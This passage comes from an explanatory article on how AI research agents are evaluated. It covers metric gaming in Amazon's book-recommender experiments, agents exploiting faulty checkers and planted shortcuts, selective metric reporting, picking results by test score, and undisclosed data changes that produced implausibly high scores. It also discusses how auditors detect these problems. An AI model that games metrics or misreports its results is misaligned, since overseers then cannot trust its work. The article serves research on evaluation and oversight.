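It is probably not the whole explanation, because newer models also make better use of a long run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The data also do not rule out some acceleration in final performance. The best candidate for a break in that trend was also December 2025, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the interval for the doubling time is wide, from 8.4 to 29.8 months.

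Both metrics are legitimate. A laboratory short of GPUs would want to know how much computing time a model saves, while one that needs the best result from a given budget would care more about final performance. But an evaluator who had chosen only one metric in advance would have reported either a sharp acceleration or steady growth from the same experiments, depending on the metric.

### A strong baseline that partly depends on luck

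Taking the best expert attempt makes the test harder for the models. Suppose three experts need 20, 30 and 40 hours to reach a certain score, and a model needs 10. Its multiplier is 2 against the best expert but 3 against the middle one. The models' scores are averages over six runs, not best attempts, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical recruited expert is probably larger than 2.3x. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the weak baselines of the optimizer papers.

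It doesn't follow that Opus 5.5 would beat the best researchers at a frontier laboratory. An average of three experts attempted each task, so the baseline depends on who happened to take part and how well their attempts went. The published interval doesn't account for this chance variation, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. The experts' performance varied widely, so a different group of 24 could have made the 2.3x figure noticeably higher or lower.

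Working through the Coder may also have put the experts at some disadvantage. On average, the monitor rejected 5.6 of their 49 proposals per run, mostly for missing details, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's 24. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so the effect on their scores may have been small.

Experts and models had equal GPU time. If they had equal budgets in dollars instead, Opus 5.5's lead would probably be larger. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the submission with the best validation score.

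### Taste or metric optimisation?

Reactions to TasteVal differed. Neil Chowdhury, who had worked with Jaffe and Sherburn on the earlier benchmark MLE-bench, called their plot the most important since METR's time-horizon chart. That chart shows the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that the test measures metric optimisation, and the machine-learning researcher David Pfau objected to the definition of taste.

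Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of Hadfield-Menell's point. They write that progress on their tasks has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. They had a language model compare 540 official submissions with the published literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known components, and a few changed a component. None of them introduced a new component, and neither did the experts' submissions. So the benchmark may not give anyone much reason to invent something, at least within 40 GPU hours.

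The tasks are also unusually convenient because scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation data come from the same source as the test data. In much of frontier research, somebody has to build such a measure first. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, about twice the figure for METR's own earlier tasks. But they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

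Still, optimising a metric can take judgment. Opus 5.5 proposed only about 24 experiments per run, too few for blind search, so it had to predict which ones were worth running. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results from the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from assuming the score would stay the same and the minimum possible given random variation. Predicting results well looks like part of what people mean by taste, even though the evaluator set the goal.

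The most useful evidence comes from a four-task variant in which Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, and they removed the validation data and scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The baseline experts had seen the metric, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. But if the drops are real, about half of the models' measured efficiency depended on having a metric to follow.

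Both models responded by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. This setup comes close to testing an agent's choice of metric without a human or model judge, because the hidden score shows whether the agent chose well. It works only because the evaluators have already decided what success means, so the agent has to guess their metric rather than work out what would be worth measuring.

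Pfau's objection concerns the word "taste". Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and say they measure only the last two. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strategic taste, which it compares to choosing a mountain to climb, from tactical taste, which it compares to choosing a route. In these terms, TasteVal measures tactical taste.

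Strategic taste may be at a very different level. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure is imperfect too, because a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly. But it gives some reason not to assume that the result for Opus 5.5 extends to the choice of problems.

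Even within tactical taste, the score misses some things and includes others that don't obviously belong. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human runs first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Most scientists would count this against its judgment, yet its average compute multiplier was higher than the experts'.

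The score also rises when the model thinks more, which the GPU budget doesn't count. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while experiments ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as before, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. In these runs, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Whether an improvement that comes from using more tokens counts as taste is partly a question of words, but it still saves GPU time for a laboratory with few GPUs and plenty of tokens.

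### From compute savings to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn chose compute efficiency partly because forecasting models can use it directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents one such model. It estimates when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One possibility in this model is a taste-only singularity, which *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes as a cycle in which AI systems do research that doubles their research taste, then use the better taste to double it again in less time.

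Whether this happens depends on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. Jaffe and Sherburn measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed about 8 points in August 2026. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with the new one has a large effect:

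| Model output | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The TasteVal estimate has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. The estimate suggests a faster rate but doesn't rule out the assumption it replaces. If the true value is near the upper end of the interval, the 51% would hardly change.

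The calculation also assumes that the compute multiplier grows as fast in frontier research as in small experiments run one at a time on a single processor, and that problem choice improves as fast as experiment design. TasteVal tests neither assumption, and the IdeaTaste result doesn't settle the matter because it measures how good models are, not how fast they improve. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

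They also put their estimate into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, where the outcome depends heavily on how much of the research AI takes over. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Choosing problems is one job that might still require human researchers.

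The forecasters have since moved in the same direction, mainly for other reasons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Kokotajlo and the other forecasters now expect AI that can replace a laboratory's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Three of them had helped to design TasteVal, but they give most weight to METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They infer from this that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model. METR's estimate is based on real research at a frontier laboratory, so it is a better basis for a forecast than eight convenient tasks. But it combines everything AI contributes, from coding to the choice of experiments, so it can't show how much of the speed-up comes from taste.

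## Amazon's book recommender: an agent that never questioned its metric

In TasteVal, a higher score means a better result because the designers defined success that way. A real product also has to be useful to customers, and an agent can raise a flawed metric while making the product worse. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* how this happened at Amazon, where they ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks, using AI agents to improve book recommendations.

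### A score that rises as clusters shrink

The agents worked in a loop called AutoResearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published as a short Python script. A language model edits the code that trains another model, runs it and keeps the edit only if the score goes up. An instruction file contains the goal and the findings of earlier experiments. The agent can see the scores but cannot change the evaluator, the program that computes them.

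Chandran and colleagues used the loop on two systems. The one that had problems sorts millions of books into a hierarchy. It converts each book's *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar books, into a sequence of codes, a little like a library shelf mark. Books with the same first code form a broad cluster, those that also share the second code form a smaller cluster inside it, and so on. The agent could adjust the settings and architecture of the model that assigns the codes.

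The main metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within each cluster are:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1 is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of books in the same first-level cluster, and L2 and L3 are the same averages for the second and third levels. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first level has the largest weight because it matters most for browsing and because books share a first code more often than a longer sequence of codes.

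This formula doesn't reward a cluster for containing enough books to browse. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. For example, three levels with 100 codes each give 1 million possible sequences, but with 1,000 codes each they give 1 billion, so most of a few million books could end up in clusters of their own.

A small example shows the effect on the score. Suppose a catalogue of 16 books has two genres, each with two subgenres, each with two authors, who have written two books each. The cosine similarity is 0.9 for books by the same author, 0.7 for books by different authors in the same subgenre, and 0.5 for books from different subgenres of the same genre. If the first-level clusters are the genres, each book shares its cluster with one book by the same author, two by the other author in its subgenre and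 four from the other subgenre. L1 is (0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.5) / 7, or about 0.61. The table compares this hierarchy with two finer ones, and gives a book alone in its cluster a similarity of 1.

| Clusters at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Books per cluster | L1 | L2 | L3 | Weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre, subgenre, author | 8, 4, 2 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Subgenre, author, single book | 4, 2, 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
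| Author, single book, single book | 2, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The last hierarchy scores best, but a customer who opens one of its top-level clusters finds only two books, both by the same author. Putting every book in its own first-level cluster would score a perfect 1.

Much the same happened at Amazon, where the deeper levels broke up into single-book clusters. Chandran and colleagues list the fixed evaluator among their safeguards against gaming. It stopped the agent from tampering with the scoring code, but the agent could still inflate the score without touching that code.

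### Guardrails and partial remedies

The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the clusters were usable. They then had three criteria: weighted coherence, genre purity (how far a cluster keeps to one genre) and median cluster size. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is structural and that no choice of settings would remove it. A researcher then designed a separate processing step to handle it outside the model.

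Their conclusion may be right, but 15 failed runs don't prove it, because the agent did not search very well. At least six times, it tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), although this had already failed and it had been instructed not to try it again.

It is also unclear how much better the hierarchy became, because Chandran and colleagues don't separate the effect of a larger codebook on the coherence score from the effects of other changes. The score more than doubled, from 0.348 for a version that engineers had tuned by hand in two or three days to 0.735 for the best run. But it had already reached 0.691 in the first phase, before the researchers added genre purity, partly because of a larger codebook. When the researchers later switched to embeddings based only on the books' content, the score fell to 0.633, and the genre requirement kept the agent from recovering the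 loss by enlarging the codebook further.

They call the underlying problem *metric fixation*, meaning that "the agent treats the metric as ground truth, not as a design choice". It optimises the metric it has but never checks whether that metric is the right one, whether the targets are achievable or whether the trade-offs make sense.

The researchers tried to reduce metric fixation in three ways. First, they showed the agent other metrics to take into account, but it still had a single target to optimise. Second, their instructions explained why each metric mattered to users, but the agent didn't reliably follow the instructions, as the repeated 100-epoch runs show. Third, people checked the results between runs, which caught the fixation early but relied on people rather than the agent to question the metric. The researchers conclude that the loop cannot run entirely without supervision.

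### The same loop with a better metric

The other system produces embeddings for finding books similar to one a customer has bought. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. That hit rate is much closer to what a bookseller wants than the similarity of books within a cluster.

Engineers had spent four weeks on the baseline, which scored 3.79%. The agents reached 6.90%, 1.82 times as high, on the best of 11 evaluation dates, and averaged 6.18% over all of them, or 1.63 times the baseline. An agent working alone reached only 4.17%. The rest of the gain came after the researchers added a second agent to fix bugs before each run and a third, the Criticizer, to suggest a new direction when progress stalled. In one case the Criticizer wrote that the problem lay in the input data, not the model, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over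 the next three experiments. The researchers added these agents one after another, so they can't fully separate the effect of the added agents from the effect of running more experiments.

While working on an unrelated change, the main agent also noticed that the baseline covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because the other books had no purchase data to learn from. It added a way to place those books by their text, although nobody had asked for this and it did not improve Recall@6. Chandran and colleagues note that the agent could find the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data. This suggests that the agent could sometimes look beyond its score when it had the relevant information.

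According to Chandran and colleagues, metric fixation could not occur in this system because it had only one target. But a single metric can still be wrong. Recall@6, for example, gives full credit for recommending the next volume of a series even if the customer would have bought it anyway. The researchers chose both metrics because they correlate with measures of real customer behaviour, but they had not yet finished testing the new systems on customers. As far as they report, the agent did not question Recall@6, and this did no visible harm because the metric was reasonably good.

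### How far the case generalises

The study covers one product at one company, and its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are older than the best models in TasteVal. More importantly, Chandran and colleagues don't describe asking the agents to challenge the metric, and they acknowledge that the loop let the agents change only the training, not the evaluation. So although these agents didn't volunteer objections, they may have been able to find some.

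An agent's instructions may also discourage objections. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to research with AI, includes a rule that an agent must never change metrics or problem definitions. The rule has a good reason behind it, since an agent had reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its results. An agent could report a flaw without breaking the rule, but the rule doesn't encourage it to. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, used a loop modelled on Karpathy's, with instructions never to pause and ask a human whether to continue. An agent with such instructions might reasonably keep optimising a metric it doubts.

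*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some broader evidence for the diagnosis. It examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and agent software, on tasks from published research. All eight tended to fail in the same way, by not properly checking their conclusions against their findings or asking whether their approach was sound. However, such failures are harder to label reliably than, say, a report that contradicts the agent's own code. The study is also mainly about how agents judge their own work, since 70 of the 100 tasks had no metric to question.

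The Quran recitation project in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, which used the same kind of loop, is a counterexample. Without prompting, both main agents reported that one answer in the training data was probably wrong, and declined to fit it. The researchers checked the answer and corrected it. But the metric had a more serious flaw, and the researchers don't mention the agents objecting to it. Only two recordings in the final test contained no recitation, and a mistake on either one added 0.5 to the error, more than the difference between the two agents. Perhaps agents notice a wrong answer more readily than a badly designed formula, though this is only one project.

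### Planting a flawed metric

An evaluator could test this by giving agents a research task with a flawed metric, such as weighted coherence without any limit on the codebook, and scoring whether they report the flaw. The test would also need tasks with sound metrics, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by objecting to everything. Suppose there are ten tasks of each kind. One agent objects to nine of the flawed metrics and eight of the sound ones, and another objects to six flawed metrics and no sound ones. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the correct objection rate gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the first agent and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for the second. The evaluator should run the test both with and without inviting agents to raise concerns, to distinguish agents that can't find the flaw from those that find it and don't report it.

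The closest existing study suggests that agents often have doubts they don't report. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, which rejected valid solutions or relied on incorrect test data. The agents raised a concern about the checker in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of 1,800 runs, but in the submitted answer in only 11.8%. Amazon's agent may also have had doubts that it never reported, and Chandran and colleagues don't describe searching its reasoning for them.

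In some runs, Gomez added a tool for reporting problems. Agents used it in 16.4% of runs when they had only the tool, and in 26.4% when they also had a written policy against gaming. Of the 154 reports, 153 described the actual fault. With both the tool and the policy, gaming fell from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%. Gomez also told agents in the prompt that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so some of the effect may come from that advice. Because Gomez did not offer the tool on problems with sound checkers, the study can't show how often agents would raise false alarms.

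A faulty checker is also easier to notice than a flawed metric like weighted coherence. When a checker rejects a correct program, the agent sees a conflict it has to explain. The Amazon agent saw no such conflict when it enlarged the codebook, because the evaluator worked as designed and the score went up.

In BAITBENCH, the score also rises without any error message. Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data of three small prediction tasks, so that an agent could get a high score with a method that fails on new data. Their judges classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. In most of these runs, most of the agents showed that they had recognised the shortcut but submitted the result anyway. About a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gaming runs included explicit doubts about whether the method was valid, compared with about 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A warning against such shortcuts reduced gaming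 by only 6 percentage points. However, the benchmark scores whether agents exploit a flaw and gives no credit for reporting it.

Models are better at finding flaws when asked to look for them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, such as a metric or baseline that doesn't fit the claim. They showed models both versions, once in each order. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design both times for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it rated single designs, which is closer to an agent's situation, it gave the sound version the higher rating 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures cover all types of flaw, and the researchers had removed the easiest pairs. On a harder subset, two other models did better when told that one design contained a flaw.

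Having one agent critique another may have a similar effect. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic reviewed another agent's plans and, in every run, changed how that agent measured or compared its results. In one run, the agent switched from measuring how smooth its output was to counting false alarms and misses on held-out data. But that agent had chosen its own metric, so the critic did not have to challenge one that people had fixed.

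The agent also needs access to evidence that could expose the flaw. *Reasoning in the loop* (2026) describes an antibody project in which an agent and a researcher asked what property of the molecule each heat-related metric should estimate, then checked the answer against the raw measurement curves. They could do this because the laboratory stored the raw data beside every metric, and the researcher had pressed the agent to read it. An agent tested with weighted coherence would also need to see the clusters, because the score alone would show only improvement.

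## A controlled test of how agents pick benchmarks and metrics

Chandran and colleagues picked the Amazon agent's metrics themselves, so their study doesn't show what the agent would have picked. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah left such choices to two AI research systems in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025). They invented a task and controlled its datasets and metrics to tell whether a system chose them on their merits, to get a flattering score, or for no good reason.

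One system, Agent Laboratory, starts with a research question, then reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report. The other, the AI Scientist v2, is one of the agents that Zou and colleagues later ran on FML-bench.

### Twenty datasets with uninformative names

Each example in the task is a sequence of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as "the sequence must contain more red symbols than blue ones", divides the sequences into two classes. The system has to train a model that predicts whether a new sequence obeys the rule.

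Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets for this task, at five levels of difficulty from easy to extreme, and gave them random names. A language model may choose a real dataset such as ImageNet simply because thousands of papers did, but these names had no reputation and gave no hint of difficulty.

Each system had to choose four of the 20 datasets, justify the choice and compare its results with the best known accuracy on each. The researchers supplied these accuracies in one version of the instructions and removed them in another. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could pick datasets on which its method had already done well.

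The instructions may have encouraged a biased choice of datasets. They required the system to explain how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths" and to demonstrate improvements over the known scores. A system that chose datasets to suit its method was partly following these instructions, so a preference for easy datasets is weaker evidence of poor judgment.

### Agent Laboratory took the first four

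Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory 1,000 times with the known scores. They stopped each run after data preparation because, in a pilot, the choice of datasets never changed after that point. The system made an explicit choice in 945 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever order the list was in. A system that picked four at random would do this once in 4,845 runs on average. Without the known scores, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 79.6% of 927 choices.

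This is *positional bias*, a preference that depends on an option's position in a list. Agent Laboratory favoured neither easy nor hard datasets, so it wasn't picking them to make its results look good, but it wasn't picking them for a useful reason either.

Positional bias is a serious problem when an evaluator gives an agent a list of datasets and grades its selection. An agent that always takes the first four will seem to be avoiding difficult cases if the list runs from easiest to hardest, and will seem unusually rigorous if the order is reversed. Since a single run can't show whether the agent chose the datasets on their merits or by their position, the evaluator has to repeat the test with the list in different orders and check whether the agent keeps choosing the same ones.

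### The AI Scientist v2 followed the known scores

The researchers used the AI Scientist v2 to generate 1,000 research ideas with the known scores and 1,000 without, and did not carry out any of them. Only about a third named their datasets, although the instructions asked for this. The table shows how difficult the named datasets were.

| Difficulty | Known scores shown (350 ideas) | Known scores hidden (308 ideas) |
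|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

With the scores hidden, the choices were close to an even 20% per level, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). A careful researcher who wanted to cover the whole range would produce an even split, but so would random picking. With the scores shown, almost half the choices came from the easiest level.

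Luo and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards easy datasets. High known scores did go with easy datasets in their test, but they are a less reliable sign of ease elsewhere. A best known accuracy of 90% is much less impressive on a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets about 50%, than on a task with 1,000 classes. A high score may also reflect years of work on a hard problem. A low score can be just as misleading. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will score only 70%. The researchers used this set-up in their other experiments and gave 70% as the best known score.

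A high known score also doesn't make the baseline easier to beat. If the best known accuracy is 98%, a new method can improve on it by at most 2 points, while a best score of 60% leaves room for up to 40. An agent aiming only to beat the baseline might do better to look for little-studied datasets with low scores. So the AI Scientist v2 may have been aiming for high absolute scores, or it may have treated a high score as a sign of a well-established dataset. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

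Whatever the reason, knowing the baseline scores changed the choice of datasets, and those scores are not a good reason to consider one dataset more representative than another. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the agent the scores only after it has chosen its datasets. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw something similar in ResearchGym, where the supplied baselines seemed to steer agents towards one kind of method.

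### Two metrics that disagree on purpose

To test whether the systems would pick the more flattering of two metrics, the researchers needed two that were equally reasonable. They defined a sequence's shape complexity, C_s, as the number of different shapes in it, and its colour complexity, C_c, as the number of different colours. Both range from 1 to 4. Each metric is an accuracy in which more complex sequences count for more:

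shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) = Σ C_s(Sᵢ) × correctᵢ / Σ C_s(Sᵢ)

colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) = Σ C_c(Sᵢ) × correctᵢ / Σ C_c(Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the i-th sequence, and correctᵢ is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a test set has four sequences, in which r, g, b and y stand for red, green, blue and yellow.

| Sequence | C_s | C_c |
|---|---|---|
| ▲r ■r ●r ◆r | 4 | 1 |
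| ▲r ■b ●r ●b | 3 | 2 |
| ▲r ▲g ■b ■r | 2 | 3 |
| ●r ●g ●b ●y | 1 | 4 |

A model that has learned the rule perfectly gets all four right, so both metrics equal 1. Suppose someone puts the wrong label on the first sequence. The model's prediction no longer matches the label, so the model loses 4 of the 10 shape points but 1 of the 10 colour points. SWA falls to 0.6 and CWA to 0.9. If the wrong label is on the last sequence instead, SWA is 0.9 and CWA is 0.6. Ordinary accuracy is 0.75 in both cases.

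Luo and colleagues planted wrong labels in the same way. They mislabelled 30% of the sequences with all four shapes in one version of the test data, and 30% of those with all four colours in the other. A simple model that scored about 95% on both metrics with clean labels got 68.0% SWA and 71.5% CWA with the shape errors, and 66.6% SWA and 61.6% CWA with the colour errors. A system could therefore gain 3 to 5 points by reporting only the better metric.

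They ran each system ten times for each combination of planted errors and listing order. No run reported CWA alone.

| System | Listed first | Metric lowered by the errors | SWA only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | SWA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | SWA | CWA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | CWA | SWA | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | CWA | CWA | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| AI Scientist v2 | SWA | SWA | 2 | 5 | 3 |
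| | SWA | CWA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| | CWA | SWA | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| | CWA | CWA | 0 | 7 | 3 |

When the instructions listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten where SWA was lower. When they listed CWA first, it usually reported both. The only possible sign that it favoured the higher score is that it left out CWA in three runs where CWA was lower and in none where CWA was higher. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

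This doesn't show that Agent Laboratory would avoid picking a flattering metric if it saw the results first. According to its logs, it chose SWA while planning, before it had any results.

The AI Scientist v2 reported neither SWA nor CWA in 16 of 40 runs. It instead used the F1 score, metrics it devised, or substitutes such as the training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data and can be low even when the model fails on new data. The instructions were slightly loose in asking for metrics "like" SWA and CWA, but they also asked for test results on the metrics provided. With fixed scoring, a script would have computed both metrics regardless of what the agent chose to report.

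The two metrics are equally valid by design, so the best a system can do is report both. This makes the test suitable for detecting selective reporting, but it can't show whether an agent would choose recall over accuracy for the rare tumours in the earlier example, where accuracy is the worse metric.

### Choosing among finished experiments

Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested whether this decision depended on test scores, which should not influence it. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original version, the training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score, and left the rest unchanged.

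| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Test scores strongly influenced the AI Scientist v2. After the reversal, it picked the experiment with the worst validation score about half the time. A method that does well in validation and badly on the test data may have a bug, so a sensible scientist would investigate the conflict rather than report whichever experiment has the highest test score.

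Selecting by test score inflates results, much as choosing among ten metrics did in the earlier example. If five methods are equally good and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. The cause here is largely the software's design, which shows test scores to the model that makes the selection. An evaluator can prevent this by withholding the scores, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in TasteVal.

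In a separate experiment, the AI Scientist v2 changed the data. Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, so a valid result should have been close to 80% or 70% at best. In four of 20 runs, the system reported at least 97%. It had used part of the dataset or generated new data, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. So fixing a benchmark in advance doesn't stop an agent from changing the data unless the evaluator also runs the final test.

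Newer agents still select results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) estimates this effect in social science, where an agent can analyse the same data in many defensible ways. An agent with a pro-immigration persona was about 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis if the result was statistically significant. The persona made little difference, because the latest models were better at resisting that kind of steering. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning case, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Transcripts show that the agents knew what they were doing, but they mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

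### What a reader of the finished paper can't see

Someone who grades an agent's choice of metric usually starts with the paper the agent wrote. Luo and colleagues tested how well this works, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Where the systems had produced too few real cases, the researchers planted the problem in the code and altered the logs to match. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs.

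| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Problems caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training or tuning | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Selective or unsuitable metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
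| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. This is unsurprising for metrics and selected results, because if an agent computes five metrics and reports two, the paper doesn't show the other three. Dataset choice was slightly easier to judge, perhaps because a paper names the datasets the agent used.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for an automatic grade. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 agent papers have a badly chosen benchmark, instead of half as in the experiment. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 87 of those 100, but it would also wrongly flag 378 (42%) of the other 900. Only 87 of its 465 flags, about 19%, would be correct. A person would have to review every flag before anyone marked an agent down.

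More recent auditors do much better when they have good records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from their own research agent's final report and exaggerated the results in 25 of them. With the agent's full records, an auditor built on GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965. With only the report, its F1 was 0.268, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. Stronger models therefore still need the records, because even a very capable auditor can't detect from the report alone that an agent wrote 58.7% where its data show 44.3%.

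Logs need to be organized so that auditors can find evidence in them. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on the records of a simpler coding agent, which were kept in one unstructured folder. The agent's report had warned that it used the same validation data to select its model and to evaluate it, and the researchers removed this warning before the audit. All three auditors missed the problem, although the evidence was still in the folder, scattered across separate experiments.

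They also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four people had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.5. The groups are very small, and the study can't separate the effect of the records from that of the auditor. But the results suggest that giving a human grader a code repository helps little by itself.

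These are mostly factual errors, where a claim contradicts the record, whereas a poor choice of metric or dataset usually contradicts nothing. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a program that traced every number in a report back to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, results files and logs. An agent that chooses an easy dataset and reports its score accurately would also pass such a check.

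A model auditor caught 23 of those 25, so it can catch problems that a mechanical check can't. But its results depended on how Dong described the task. When it reviewed scientific code, it flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, partly for solving only one step of the problem. After Dong reworded the task to focus on that step, it flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones, 72.8% instead of 87.7%. A few of the flags on correct programs may have been justified, because some of the instructions contradicted themselves.

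A mechanical check also has to establish where a number came from, not only that it exists. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers in 18 of the papers that agents had written for the follow-up tasks in *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. Anyone grading a comparison with a baseline should check that both numbers come from the same metric and test data.

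### Do newer agents choose better?

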